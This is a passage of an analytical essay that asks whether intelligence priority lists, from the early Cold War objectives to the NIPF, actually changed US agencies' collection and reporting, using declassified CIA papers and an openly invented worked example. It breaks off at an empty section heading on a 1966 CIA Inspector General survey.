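# Do intelligence priority lists change what agencies collect and produce?

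## What a priority list is and how its effect could be shown

An intelligence priority list is a standing, authoritative statement of the subjects on which a government most wants intelligence. Governments issue such lists because they cannot pay for nearly enough satellites, intercept stations, agents and analysts to learn everything they want to know. The current US list is the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, or NIPF. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* (2021) calls it "perhaps the single most important administrative tool" for managing US intelligence. Whether such a list changes what agencies collect and write is less settled.

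Collectors are the organisations and officers that obtain information from sources such as human agents, intercepted signals and imagery. Producers turn that information into finished reports and estimates. Some agencies do both; for example, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) runs human sources and also employs analysts. The requirement comes between the list and the collector. It states particular information to collect, so it is more specific than a priority. For example, a requirement under the priority "Russian ground forces" might be information about the armour on a new Russian tank. Abdalla and Davies (2021), in *Intelligence, Policy, and the Mandate*, use such a tank to show how fast requirements multiply, since anyone who asks about the armour soon also wants to know about the firepower, crew, sensors, communications, repair intervals and component supply chains.

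In their account, officials draw up a list roughly as follows. Policymakers tell a coordinating body inside the intelligence agencies what they need to know, which produces a long wish list. The coordinating body removes duplicates and requests that the agencies could not meet. The senior intelligence official adjusts what remains and sends it to cabinet-level officials, who settle the final list. The needs then become formal requirements, each with a priority level. In the United States, the senior intelligence official was the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI) until 2005 and has been the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) since.

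Textbooks treat this procedure as part of the intelligence cycle. *Understanding the Intelligence Cycle* (Phythian 2013) sets out the usual American version, which has five stages. Policymakers ask for intelligence on a subject (planning and direction); collectors gather raw information (collection); specialists decrypt, translate and sift it (processing); analysts work out what it means (analysis); and the finished product goes back to the people who asked (dissemination), whose decisions raise new questions and restart the cycle. British and NATO versions have four stages because they merge processing and analysis. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* describes the cycle as still the "implicit organizing schema" in recent discussion of artificial intelligence in analysis. In the cycle, a priority list belongs to the first stage and directs all the later ones, so if agencies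 worked this way, there would be little doubt that lists change what they collect and produce.

### Issued and released

"Publishing" intelligence priorities can mean two things. A government can issue a list internally as a standing directive that binds its agencies, usually in secret, or it can release all or part of a list to the public. A directive can be in force for decades without being released, and collectors may never have treated a minister's public list of national concerns as an instruction.

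The Office of the DNI has published the directive that governs who sets the NIPF's priorities and how, Intelligence Community Directive 204, on its website, but the ranking itself is classified. When the DNI revised the directive in January 2021, he added a provision for "a releasable version of the national priorities matrix", but the Federation of American Scientists explains that this version was intended for the governments of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Abdalla and Davies observe that the public generally knows a nation's highest security priorities anyway, because politicians talk about them. The details of who is to look at what remain secret.

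Issuing a priority list to agencies could change what they collect through orders, money and permissions. Releasing the list to the public could at most change collection indirectly, by letting legislators, journalists or foreign governments react to it. Public release also affects how much outsiders can check. Most of what historians know about the effect of issued lists comes from inquiries, leaks, and documents that governments declassified long afterwards.

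The United States has the longest public record, and it has changed its system several times.

| System | Date | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Priority National Intelligence Objectives (PNIOs) | from 1950 | A standing list of objectives that the DCI issued by formal directive |
| Key Intelligence Questions (KIQs) | 1970s | A shorter list of named questions, introduced by DCI William Colby |
| National Intelligence Topics | late 1970s | A successor list of priority questions under DCI Stansfield Turner |
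| Presidential tiers | 2 March 1995 | A directive from President Bill Clinton that put subjects into tiers numbered from 0, the most urgent, to 4 |
| National Intelligence Priorities Framework (NIPF) | from 2003 | The present system for ranking intelligence topics, now under the DNI |

Each of these changes has a date, so researchers looking for effects can compare what the agencies were doing before and after it.

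### From list to report

Suppose a government raises a foreign submarine programme to the top of its list. Someone must first turn the subject into requirements, such as finding out when the new boat will go to sea and how quiet it is. Someone must then task a collector, which means assigning an organisation a specific job, such as photographing the shipyard every week or finding an engineer who works there. The collector must succeed, and an analyst must then write a report that would not otherwise have existed. If any of these steps fails, the higher ranking does not change what is reported.

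The first link often breaks. Abdalla and Davies describe policymakers' requests as often too vague to act on, or so specific that they restrict collectors too much. Some policymakers make no request and expect the agencies to know what they want, which leaves middle managers guessing. The second link can fail because agencies also answer to their own departments. For example, an intelligence agency inside a defence ministry serves that ministry's needs first, and its managers may move money from national priorities to departmental ones. At the third link, physical constraints can delay collection. A satellite operator can often respond to a new task much sooner than an officer who has to find, recruit and test a human source.

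Given an intact chain, a list could make a difference in at least four ways.

The most direct way a priority list can change what agencies collect and produce is by steering effort. Officers and analysts have limited hours, and a ranked list gives their managers a reason to spend those hours on one subject and refuse another. It also gives one agency grounds to demand help from another. Abdalla and Davies think this matters a good deal, because good sense alone does not make agencies with separate budgets and ministers cooperate, and a national document can specify which one leads.

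A list can also guide how money is divided. According to Abdalla and Davies, the requirements with the highest priority receive the largest share of the budget, and the share falls with rank. They give no spending figures by subject to support this, and they also repeat a remark by the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal that resources drive priorities, which reverses the cause and effect. They add that as many as eight fiscal-year budgets may be in use or in preparation in the United States at any time, so officials would have committed money long before a change of rank made this spring.

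A priority list can also affect what agencies collect because risky collection needs approval from above, and a high rank helps an agency argue for it. After the Soviet Union shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 spy plane, the White House was reluctant to approve U-2 flights over Cuba, but during the missile crisis of October 1962 it readily approved low-level flights that were far more dangerous. Abdalla and Davies interpret this as a change in relative priority that led to permission. It would be hard to attribute the change to a list, though, because the missiles made Cuba urgent and would have made the flights acceptable regardless of the island's place in any standing document.

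The remaining way is that a standing list can hold a place for a slow-moving subject that policymakers aren't currently asking about, since their attention follows the news and the electoral calendar. Advocates of a neglected subject usually have this effect in mind. But rank is relative, so protecting one subject makes another more likely to be neglected. Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence failure whom Abdalla and Davies cite, has suggested that priority lists come close to predicting failures, since agencies are most likely to be caught off guard on the subjects at the bottom.

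### Reasons for doubt

Priority lists may have less effect than expected, partly because the people who write them know less than the people who carry them out. A minister can rank a subject without knowing whether anyone has access to it, what gaining access would take, or what an agency would have to give up. CIA staff saw this early. A text quoted in *Synthesizing with Clients* argues for putting an officer of ORE, then the agency's analytic office, in the room with National Security Council staff, because a user who learns what the office can do may enlarge, shrink or redirect his request. Economists would recognize the relationship between those who set priorities and the agencies as a principal–agent problem, in which one party gives the instructions, another holds the information, and the second can often satisfy the letter of an instruction while carrying on much as before. Secrecy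 makes the problem worse, since few outsiders can compare what an agency reports about its own compliance with what it did.

Lists also grow, because each crisis adds new requirements. Abdalla and Davies find that governments rarely match these with more resources or with cuts elsewhere, so the agencies stretch what they have. In the 1950s, a survey compared the requirements list of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, to the Washington telephone directory. A list that long hardly constrains anyone, because some entry will cover whatever a collector is doing.

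Another objection is that the cycle itself is a fiction. Its best-known proponent is Arthur Hulnick, who spent seven years in US Air Force intelligence and 28 in the CIA before teaching at Boston University. In *What's Wrong with the Intelligence Cycle* (2006), Hulnick argued that the cycle does not describe what really happens, starting with its first step, because policy officials rarely give collectors guidance. He restated the case in a chapter of Phythian's collection, where he writes that policymakers want intelligence officers to tell them what to worry about. The requirements that managers work from come partly from guesses about what policymakers want and mostly from inside the intelligence system. Collection and analysis run in parallel. Collectors always have more gaps to fill than they can manage and do not wait for fresh targeting, while analysts have large stores of data and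 can write without new material. He makes an exception for tactical military intelligence and private firms, where the cycle fits well because the person who commissions the work is close to those who do it. Hulnick's evidence is mainly his own long career in one country's agencies, so it shows how the work looked to him in several jobs but not how often guidance came or what followed.

Philip Davies, Kristian Gustafson and Ian Rigden reply in the same collection. They helped to rewrite the British armed forces' intelligence doctrine between 2009 and 2011, when some colleagues wanted to scrap the intelligence cycle and others wanted to keep it. They recast direction, collection, processing and dissemination as the "core functions" of intelligence, and British doctrine adopted the change. The doctrine therefore still treated direction as something that any intelligence organisation must do,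 even though it no longer arranged the functions in a simple cycle. But doctrine prescribes what should happen, and a British manual is poor evidence of what American collectors do in practice.

Davies's later article with Abdalla responds to Hulnick more directly. They cite him and agree that policymakers often fail to engage but, unlike him, they treat this as a malfunction with consequences. They argue that agencies that nobody directs toward a subject will lack the money, cooperation and permission to cover it, and that inquiries will then blame the collectors or the analysts. They add that agencies tend to deliver accurate intelligence when told to watch something, but cite no study for this. The two sides largely agree about how policymakers behave but disagree about what would happen if policymakers did give direction, and neither measures this.

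*US Intelligence Support to Decision Making* (2009) makes the opposite complaint, that the requirements-driven process hinders the new insights decision-makers need when the world is changing. This could be true only if requirements steer people's work. Both complaints may be true if policymakers contribute little to the requirements but junior officers still feel bound by them. The list would then have an effect, but that effect would come from the managers who filled it in, not from policymakers.

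### What would count as evidence

Comparing the list with the agencies' output would probably show that the top subjects get the most reports, but that would be weak evidence that the list changed what the agencies produced.

The list may simply record what agencies already do, since they help write it. In Abdalla and Davies's account, the coordinating body removes requests that the agencies could not meet, and this step alone will make the list resemble existing capabilities. Managers also have a motive to get their current work listed, because budget officers fund a subject more readily if it is already on the list.

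Alternatively, list and effort may both follow the same events. When a war breaks out, officials raise the country's rank and collectors turn to it in the same week, but the collectors would have done so without the new ranking. Policy can also be the common cause. Abdalla and Davies attribute the weak American coverage of Iran before the 1979 revolution to an artificially low priority, which deprived the agencies of money and permission until about two months before the Shah's fall. But they trace the low priority to successive administrations' willingness to honor the Shah's request to stay out of Iranian domestic affairs. A president who had made that choice might well have refused the agencies permission even if Iran had been at the top of the list.

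Relabelling also makes a list's effect harder to show. If managers must file every report under a listed priority, reports will appear under a new priority on its first day, but some will cover matters that the same analysts were covering the month before under another heading.

A convincing case for an effect would therefore need three observations. Effort should shift after the list changes by more than it was already shifting. Work on subjects that lost rank should shrink or stop, because a list that only adds work does not set priorities. And effort on listed subjects should grow relative to effort on comparable unlisted subjects, which are affected by the same news and politics.

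An invented example shows how these tests work. An agency has 200 collection officers. Its government issues a new list that puts one missile programme at the top and moves an old border dispute to the bottom. A similar missile programme in a neighbouring country is just as much in the news but is on neither the old list nor the new one. The table gives made-up numbers of officers on each subject in the year before the new list and the year after, in two versions of events.

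| Subject (invented) | Year before | Year after, version 1 | Year after, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile programme, now at the top | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Similar programme, left off | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Border dispute, now at the bottom | 60 | 58 | 30 |
| Everything else | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 248 | 200 |

In both versions the favoured programme gains 30 officers, and an official defending the list could truthfully quote that figure. In version 1, the programme left off the list also gained 20. If the two programmes are comparable, shared events account for 20 of the 30, and the most that one could credit to the list is (50 − 20) − (40 − 20) = 10 officers. The border dispute lost only two people, and because the agency grew by 48, it never had to choose between subjects. A working priority list would produce a result like version 2, where the comparison programme did not grow,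 the difference is (50 − 20) − (20 − 20) = 30, and all 30 officers came from the subject that had dropped to the bottom.

Even version 2 could mislead. If most of the favoured programme's growth, from 20 officers to 45, came in the months before the list was published, managers might have been acting on a draft, or the drafters might have been describing what managers were already doing. If the agency had taken ten of the 30 officers from the comparison programme and only 20 from the border dispute, subtracting the comparison programme's change from the favoured programme's would give 40, more than the favoured programme gained. And the 30 extra officers might produce nothing that an analyst could use, so the reports have to be counted too.

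Judging the quality of reports adds to the problems of counting them. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes three tests that agencies have tried. They ask whether a report meets professional standards of argument and sourcing, whether its forecasts came true, and whether it affected a decision. All three apply only to existing reports. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for ministers, reviewed 36 of its own papers on communist intentions and judged 25 correct, three wrong and eight not yet proved incorrect. Over the same period, Riehle notes, the committee had completely missed the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and the North Korean attack on the South in 1950. A review of finished papers leaves out subjects that nobody covered, so it would miss any effect of priorities on neglected subjects.

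## Directives and insiders' accounts: the Cold War objectives

The CIA has declassified many of the papers behind the first American priority lists, including the directives, disputes over their wording, and articles in which intelligence officers discussed whether the lists were useful. The fullest account is Ludwell Montague's *Priority National Intelligence Objectives*. Montague belonged to the Board of National Estimates, the CIA panel that prepared the government's agreed assessments for policymakers and, from 1954, also drafted the list. He was replying to Clyde Heffter's article *A Fresh Look at Collection Requirements*. Heffter's experience was all in clandestine collection. Both men wrote around 1960 for *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's classified in-house journal, so their readers worked with the lists and could contradict what the two men wrote.

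### A military list becomes the national list

In December 1947 the National Security Council (1947), the president's committee on foreign and defence policy, ordered the DCI to prepare a "comprehensive outline of national intelligence objectives" for foreign countries, and then to select from it, from time to time, the items of priority interest. The order rested on the assumption that cataloguing every subject had to come before choosing the important ones.

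In February 1948 the DCI issued DCID 4/1, which listed 15 kinds of information wanted about every foreign area but never led to a priority list. The last kind, in the CIA's *National Intelligence Objectives* (1948), was the area's plans for sabotage, espionage and subversion against the United States. In the CIA's *IAC-D-50/3, National Intelligence Objectives* (1954), a bundle of memoranda on rewriting the priority list, the Board judged the 15 kinds too abstract to help anyone pick out what was critical. According to Montague, there were no priority objectives until 1950, and those did not draw on the 1948 list.

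They came from the military. In May 1950 the Joint Intelligence Committee, a defence body, approved a list of five critical objectives concerning the Soviet Union, all of them about its military capabilities. In September DCI Roscoe Hillenkoetter issued much the same text to every agency as DCID 4/2, with two general items on political warfare added at the end. Under the CIA's *Director of Central Intelligence Directive No. 4/2*, collectors and producers were to give "the highest priority" to Soviet capabilities and intentions in seven respects:

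1. attacking the continental United States;
2. attacking American possessions, Western Europe or countries around the Soviet border;
3. interfering with American strategic air attack;
4. interfering with American movement of men and material by sea;
5. producing and stockpiling atomic and other critical weapons;
6. creating dangerous situations anywhere in the world without committing Soviet forces;
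7. interfering with American political, psychological and economic measures.

The armed services had listed what they already wanted to know, and four months later a directive made the same information a priority for every agency. Heavy collection on Soviet bombers and bases in 1951 would therefore be poor evidence of the directive's effect, especially as the Korean War had begun in June 1950.

DCID 4/2 seems to have mattered when requests competed for the same collector. Montague reports that the Board heard that the list's military character led to claims that any item of military information took priority over any other information, even when the other information was far more relevant to national security. This is the most direct testimony that the early list altered collection, by giving military customers a document to cite that other customers lacked. But it is second-hand, and Montague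 gives no example of a collector turning down a political question for a military one.

The Intelligence Advisory Committee, where the heads of the intelligence agencies met under the DCI, took up the complaint in August 1953, just after the Korean armistice. It told the Board to study the list and propose a revision. Two papers of October 1953 strengthened the case for change. A national estimate concluded that the Kremlin would probably avoid open military action in the near term and that the active threat was a political campaign to undermine the Western position. NSC 162/2, the president's new basic security policy, called for intelligence on friendly and neutral states as well as on the Soviet bloc. The Board studied the list for ten months and then spent six more negotiating with the other agencies.

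### What the armed services fought to keep

The Board normally dealt with the estimates staffs of the Army, Navy and Air Force, but this time the services passed the matter to their chiefs of collection. According to the CIA memoranda of December 1954, these officers assumed at the first meeting that any CIA proposal was a trap, and they refused to change DCID 4/2 significantly. The services later replaced some of them with front-office staff, who accepted a longer list that included non-military subjects and then attached a footnote.

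The footnote concerned the top category, which the Board wanted to reserve for three problems: the likelihood of war, the Soviet ability to deliver a "knockout blow" against the United States, and the Soviet ability to prevent the United States from delivering one. The services wanted to replace the last two with a general reference to Soviet military capabilities. Under their wording, a question about Soviet army trucks would have had the same priority for spies as a question about long-range bombers, and the newly added political subjects would have ranked below both. The Board called this an attempt to perpetuate the "automatic priority" that military matters already had.

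The Board also objected that a heading covering all of Soviet military power did not show where guided missiles stood relative to other topics. The Intelligence Advisory Committee had asked in October for objectives worded to make that clear. The State Department's representative sided with the Board, but he added that if the services got their wording, an item from the second category should move up too. The Board expected the services to offer State that trade. It advised the DCI, Allen Dulles, to take the dispute to the National Security Council if he had to.

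The memoranda end before the decision, but the list in force ten months later is closer to the Board's wording than to the services'. The CIA's *Director of Central Intelligence Directive No. 4/5* (1955) lists four objectives under First Priority: Soviet strategy and intentions, Chinese strategy and intentions, Soviet capabilities for nuclear attack and air defence, and clandestine delivery of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It places the general capabilities of the Soviet and satellite armed forces under Second Priority.

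Officials seldom fight this hard over wording they expect everyone to ignore, so the quarrel is good evidence that the services thought a top rank would get them more of the collectors' time, but weaker evidence that it did. The memoranda also present only the Board's side. The Board was arguing that estimators, not collectors, should write the list, so it had reason to portray the collectors as men who thought only of "procedural advantage or disadvantage" for their own agencies.

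DCID 4/4, which the DCI issued on 14 December 1954, set the pattern for later lists. It had three priority categories, with no ranking within each. The Board had rejected a single list in strict order as unworkable and too rigid.

| Directive | Date | What it set out |
|---|---|---|
| DCID 4/1 | February 1948 | 15 general kinds of information, for every foreign area |
| DCID 4/2 | September 1950 | Seven objectives on the Soviet Union, the five military ones first |
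| DCID 4/2, revised | June 1952, August 1953 | Extended to the satellites and China; an eighth objective on clandestine attack |
| DCID 4/4 | December 1954 | A longer list in three categories, with non-military subjects |
| DCID 4/5 | October 1955 | A revision of DCID 4/4 |
| DCID 1/2 | September 1958 | The general outline that the 1947 order had called for |
| DCID 1/3 | January 1961 | The priority list of Montague's day, adjusted to events |
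| DCID 1/3, revised | January 1963 | 47 objectives in four categories |

DCID 1/2 was a formality. Montague writes that the agencies already had a working outline from 1951 in the instructions for a series of country surveys, and that the DCI published the directive to satisfy the letter of the order. People fairly complained that the directive was useless because it covered everything, but the National Security Council had asked for it to cover everything.

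### Four rules for choosing objectives

An annex gave the drafters criteria for what belonged on the priority list. The version in the Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Criteria for Determining Priority National Intelligence Objectives* (1955) contains four sensible rules, all of which proved hard to follow.

Objectives had to relate directly to the intelligence needed for making and carrying out national security policy. The Board could judge this because it prepared estimates for the National Security Council and knew which questions the estimators had struggled to answer. The requirement kept out subjects that interested only one office, and it meant the list grew out of questions policymakers were already asking. Neglected subjects that no policy paper had raised would therefore have had trouble getting on the list.

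Objectives also had to be limited to critical problems that needed special attention, since ordinary collection and research would supply most of what policymakers required. Analysts pushed to add subjects because they feared that anything left off the list would get no attention. *The Guiding of Intelligence Collection*, a conference talk by the CIA estimator William Bundy that the journal printed in 1959, says the list had grown from seven or eight items to about 50. A committee that reviewed the list in 1963, with Montague as a member, found it "overloaded" with subjects that belonged to normal coverage. Its draft report, the CIA's *Priority National Intelligence Objectives* (1963), records that 27 of the 47 objectives concerned communist countries and the other 20 named 31 further countries. The analysts' fear is evidence that the list influenced collection, because they would hardly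 have lobbied for places on a list that they thought collectors ignored, but the subjects they added reduced the priority that each place gave.

The list was also meant to last, so drafters were to leave out urgent but passing topics, since these would get special treatment anyway. Bundy agreed that if communists revolted in an imaginary Ruritania, the agencies would make a top-priority effort whatever the country's rank the day before. This implies that the list had least influence when collectors were working hardest. The aim of a lasting list also conflicted with the Council's order to choose priorities "on a current basis". The compromise was to revise the list yearly, though revisions sometimes took eighteen months to arrive.

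Finally, an objective had to be specific enough to guide the division of resources but not so specific that it became a requirement. Montague thought this the most difficult rule to apply and the source of most complaints from collectors. It conflicted with the rule on durability, because specific statements go out of date. The 1963 committee gave Africa's new states as an example. Policymakers would care about their stability for years, and the agencies needed more people on the region. To avoid such a broad heading, the drafters had named only the countries that looked critical in December 1962, among them Algeria, Ghana, the Congo and Kenya. They had left out South Africa, where the committee considered a violent racial conflict predictable but not imminent. The committee wanted a broad list that looked about five years ahead and a supplement every quarter.

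The stakes for the United States determined each listed subject's rank. First Priority objectives were those that would help the government to anticipate and counter foreign actions with the "gravest consequences", or to encourage foreign actions of the "greatest benefit". Second Priority meant serious consequences or great benefit, and Third Priority meant harmful consequences or substantial benefit. These definitions leave out how much the agencies already knew and whether anyone could find out more, both of which a collector needs to know when deciding what to do each day.

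### One objective on its way to the field

Montague described the list as only the first step in a process that ended with someone in the field answering a question. For example, estimators gave First Priority on the 1955 list to Soviet capabilities for nuclear attack and for defence against air attack because they judged these problems critical.

Specialist committees then wrote annexes that divided some objectives into narrower subjects. The next directive, DCID 4/6, had a corresponding objective, and in November 1957 an annex on guided missiles from the Intelligence Advisory Committee (1957) divided its air-defence part into surface-to-air missiles, air-to-air missiles and missiles that could shoot down other missiles. The annex also covered the institutes and plants that developed and built missiles. The committee members had some choice in how to divide the subject, since they could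 have done it by region, factory or date of deployment.

The rest of this example is invented, but the procedure is Montague's. An analyst wants to know how many surface-to-air missiles the Soviet Union can build in a year. He identifies the facts he needs, then sets aside those he can find in the files or through research, and then those that routine collection will bring in. Only the remaining facts, perhaps the output of a single factory, deserve a priority effort. Montague asked analysts to exercise "discrimination and restraint" at this stage, but they had little incentive to do so, because an analyst who claimed priority for everything connected with missiles risked only a refusal.

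The analyst must next write a question that a source can answer. Bundy warned that a request for only a plant's production capacity was useless to a collector. The source might be a former worker with no technical training who could still remember the floor space, the height of the stacks or the size of the loading bays. Which sources can help therefore depends on the wording, and two analysts with the same objective might write requirements that suit different sources.

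Bundy thought the choice of collector was probably the weakest part of the whole process. The CIA's Office of Central Reference registered, numbered and forwarded most requirements that passed between agencies, but it didn't police them. Bundy had heard that more than half of the requirements in the inter-agency system arrived "cold", meaning that nobody had warned the collectors or asked them what they could do.

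The collection office then decided whether to take the job. Montague insisted that the objectives alone could never settle this, and that collection officers had to choose mainly on their professional knowledge of what their methods could deliver. The question about the factory might suit an interviewer of returning German scientists but be hopeless for an agent in Leningrad, so only the interviewer should give it priority. If the office accepted the question, a case officer in the field would adapt it again to what a particular source could see and understand.

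Before anyone asks a source about loading bays, at least six groups of people have used their own judgment, and only the estimators who wrote the list considered the whole range of national priorities when they did. The objective affects the result, because without it the analyst would have had a weaker case for the collector's time. But the same objective could have led to thousands of other questions, or to none.

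### A constitution without courts

Heffter began his explanation of the confusion with the word "requirement", which he thought people used for three different things. The first is an inventory of needs, a list that an office publishes to no one in particular, hoping someone will respond. The second is a directive, an order from a higher level to a lower one. The third is a request between equals, which the collector may decline.

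His example of an inventory was a set of lists that the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence revised three times a year. Most collectors used them selectively, and some heads of stations and branches refused to handle them because they were "not really requirements". Most of the traffic consisted of requests, including most of the papers numbered "RD", for "Requirement Directive". The requests that worked best were often ones that the collector had invited once he had access to a source. He would tell an analyst that he had, say, a traveller about to leave for Moscow, and the analyst would write questions to suit.

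Heffter wrote that requests would be enough if collectors could meet every need. Because they could not, someone had to set priorities and issue them as a directive. The most authoritative directive available was the Priority National Intelligence Objectives, a four-page document binding on the whole intelligence community. He compared it to a constitution, which needs laws and courts to interpret it, and found few equivalents of either. Analysts regularly cited an objective to support a request, and they could nearly always find one that fitted. He thought this helped about as much in choosing between two requests as citing the US Constitution in a suburban zoning dispute. If a collector was not persuaded, the analyst could appeal to only one impartial authority, the United States Intelligence Board, which was the committee of agency heads at the top of the system.

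The closest thing spies had to a body of laws was a series of target lists, which an interagency committee on clandestine collection priorities had issued since 1951. The lists named the information and installations that the CIA's clandestine service should go after. The Soviet list grew from 18 targets in 1952 to 379 in 1956. Bundy recalled the early lists as massive shopping lists covering almost anything that seemed to bear on Soviet power. The committee later issued selective extracts and short lists of the highest-priority installations, and Bundy believed that by 1959 clandestine collectors had, for the first time, a fairly reliable standard for judging incoming requests.

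Heffter was less impressed, because the committee gave each target the rank of the objective it served. Since the objectives for the communist bloc were all First or Second Priority, a list of 300 targets might have 100 in the first rank and 200 in the second, which would give a station chief little help in deciding where to begin. The method also assumed that a fact is as important as its subject. If one report would supply a hundredth of the answer to a First Priority question and another would supply half the answer to a Second Priority one, the method would rank the first report higher, though most people would rather have the second. And some objectives didn't require spies. The economic stability of a friendly country might rank high among national concerns, but a diplomat could read about it in the newspapers.

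Heffter also noticed that analysts who sent requests to the clandestine service hardly ever cited the target lists. The lists were detailed and more than a hundred times as long as the objectives, so they should have been much easier to cite. Yet few requests concerned subjects that the lists specifically covered, even for the communist bloc, although the same analysts had supplied the lists' contents. Heffter wondered whether some of them treated the lists as a formal exercise, or whether the lists contained only things that nobody expected to get on an ordinary working day. He also asked whether the idea that requirements "derive" from objectives was a "convenient but misleading fiction". Perhaps people routinely thought of their questions independently and matched them to an objective afterwards.

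Lowell Dunleigh, another clandestine requirements officer, viewed the same documents more favorably in *Spy at Your Service, Sir* (1959). He found the objectives more valuable with each revision and said that collectors were increasingly using the target lists. But in the case he described in most detail, the priorities came from a meeting between analysts and collectors. A group of economic analysts had listed the industrial plants on which they wanted information, and covering them all fully would have taken all the collectors' resources. When representatives of the two sides met, they found that the analysts needed only certain missing facts about production. They agreed on an order of importance among the plants and the kind of information needed on each, which gave the collectors a usable ranking.

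### Why directives suited machines better than spies

Heffter argued that directives worked best where collectors were under somebody's command, where one customer mattered far more than the others, or where a single method of collection had precise and known limits. Technical collection often met the last condition. If an intercept station can listen to only one of two transmitters, everyone can see that choosing one means losing the other, and a ranking settles which to choose. Heffter reported that directives for technical collection against the Soviet bloc had been "relatively successful".

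Clandestine collection was nearly the opposite case. It used many methods at once, its limits were hard to know in advance, and it served every agency but answered to none of them. Its collectors needed direction most but were the hardest to direct, because no one could tell what a station would give up by pursuing a new target without knowing what it would have obtained otherwise.

Bundy's favourite example, Bletchley, fits this argument. He had worked at the British codebreaking centre during the Second World War, when those who controlled collection, those who processed the intercepts and those who produced the finished intelligence had offices side by side. A weekly control meeting took about an hour. Neither of the reasons he gave for its success had anything to do with a national list. The focus was almost wholly military, so priorities were seldom controversial, and there was a single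 collection system whose capacity everyone understood.

Some evidence conflicts with Heffter's report of success in technical collection. In 1955 a task force of the Hoover Commission, an outside inquiry into the organisation of the executive branch, examined the intelligence agencies. In its report, published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1950–1955*, the task force expressed great concern about the "inadequate guidance" that the responsible board was giving to the National Security Agency, the largest technical collector. Guidance may have improved by the time Heffter wrote, about five years later. His reasoning about visible trade-offs is persuasive, but he admitted that his own experience lay outside technical collection, so his report of success there is only one officer's impression.

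Bundy judged that the objectives carried most weight with collectors that existed to serve other agencies and had no parent department to tell them what mattered. Diplomats and military attachés, by contrast, worked mainly for their own departments. The State Department sent DCID 4/5 to all its diplomatic posts in December 1955, but four years later Bundy observed that an ambassador hardly thought of his reporting as answering a requirement. He also observed that attachés mostly judged what was needed from their daily cables with headquarters.

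### The gap below the list

Montague accepted most of what Heffter said about the confusion but denied that the list was to blame. He argued that no rewording of the objectives could tell a collector which of two requests to take. A list detailed enough to do that would have to rank every requirement from every agency, and the people ranking them would need something like the existing objectives to guide them. He placed the fault "in the gap" between the objectives and the competition to win priority for individual requirements. Montague had an interest in defending the list because his office wrote it, but his reasoning is hard to fault, and Heffter also thought that a single system for ranking every requirement would be impractical.

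In 1954 the Board itself asked for a review of how the agencies turned objectives into requirements, and the DCI gave the job to his special assistant. Richard Bissell (1955), in *Coordination of Requirements*, a draft report dated 29 March, recorded the other agencies' replies that their requirements were already responsive to DCID 4/4, that the existing arrangements were adequate, and that they needed no new procedure.

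DCID 4/4 was then fifteen weeks old. The Board had spent sixteen months replacing a list that it thought pushed collectors toward military trivia. If the agencies' requirements fitted the new list so soon, the requirements may have been sound all along, or the new objectives may have been broad enough to cover whatever the agencies were doing. Bissell's draft mentions no requirement that an agency withdrew or rewrote. If none was withdrawn, the new list fails the simplest test of an effect, although the agencies had every reason to tell an investigator that all was well.

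The CIA's Office of Current Intelligence proposed two committees as a remedy. One would list the intelligence that DCID 4/4 called for, and the other, made up of the people who ran the collection systems, would write the requirements and divide up the tasks. Other CIA offices were divided, and even the Board's own Office of National Estimates seemed not to favour the idea. Bissell recommended no new mechanism. He thought analysts already got enough guidance on DCID 4/4 from the programme of estimates, since each estimate's terms of reference set out what its contributors should cover. If he was right, the programme of estimates directed analysts more closely than DCID 4/4 itself did.

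Montague wrote that the gap was still there six years later. Heffter suggested that the Intelligence Board's specialist committees make more systematic use of their existing authority to set priorities within their own fields. Montague replied that the Board of National Estimates had been recommending this for years. The CIA took up the question again in a 1966 survey, before the 1968 revision of the list.

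### How much the testimony can bear

Heffter and Montague both reported that the objectives were too general to settle practical choices and that nobody had filled the gap between the objectives and the requirements. Their accounts are most believable where they agree, because one spoke for collectors and the other for estimators, and each could have blamed the other's side. Bundy, who spoke before either of them wrote, similarly said that an objective had to go through many stages of translation before it became real guidance.

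The claims that the lists worked have weaker support. Bundy made the most definite one, saying he had "no doubt" that the annexes on atomic energy and guided missiles had a marked effect on how the agencies divided their effort. He gave no figures, and he worked in the office that drafted the objectives. For two years he had also chaired the group through which the agencies reported on their own performance to the National Security Council. He complained that its reports contained "backside protection" because people would not admit their faults in front of others.

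Guided missiles are still the subject on which the priority list is most likely to have had a real effect. The annex was specific about them, and Bundy described a high-level committee, set up in March 1958, which had produced what may have been the first inventory of everything the agencies were using to learn about them. But the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Missiles would have drawn people and money in 1958 even without a list, and the officers' articles give no figures that could separate the list's influence from Sputnik's. Bundy, Heffter and Montague also name no subject that collectors dropped because it had lost rank.

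The gaps that remained in collection are better evidence of the list's results than anyone's opinion of the system. Soviet capabilities for attacking the United States had topped the list since September 1950, but in November 1954 the Intelligence Advisory Committee (1954) still reported "serious gaps" in what it knew of the Soviet ability to launch a nuclear attack. The next year, the Hoover Commission's task force was "deeply concerned" by how little information was coming from behind the Iron Curtain. Top priority had not given collectors access to this information. The committee cited the gaps in its knowledge, not DCID 4/2, when it asked for reconnaissance flights and aerial photography. Its memorandum went to President Eisenhower, who alone made the decision on overflights, according to the U.S. State Department's *Organization of U.S. Intelligence*.

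## Internal inspection: the CIA survey of 1966

Bundy, Heffter and Montague had all worked with the objectives they judged. In 1966 the CIA's Inspector General, who examined the agency's own offices for its director, had three inspectors study the requirements system. Their report, *Foreign Intelligence Collection Requirements* (1966), was the agency's first attempt to examine all its collection requirements together. The inspectors found no convincing evidence that attempts to set priorities for the whole intelligence community had changed how "a single man-hour or dollar" was spent on collection. They were referring to the PNIOs and the target list for clandestine collectors.

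### Three inspectors and their evidence

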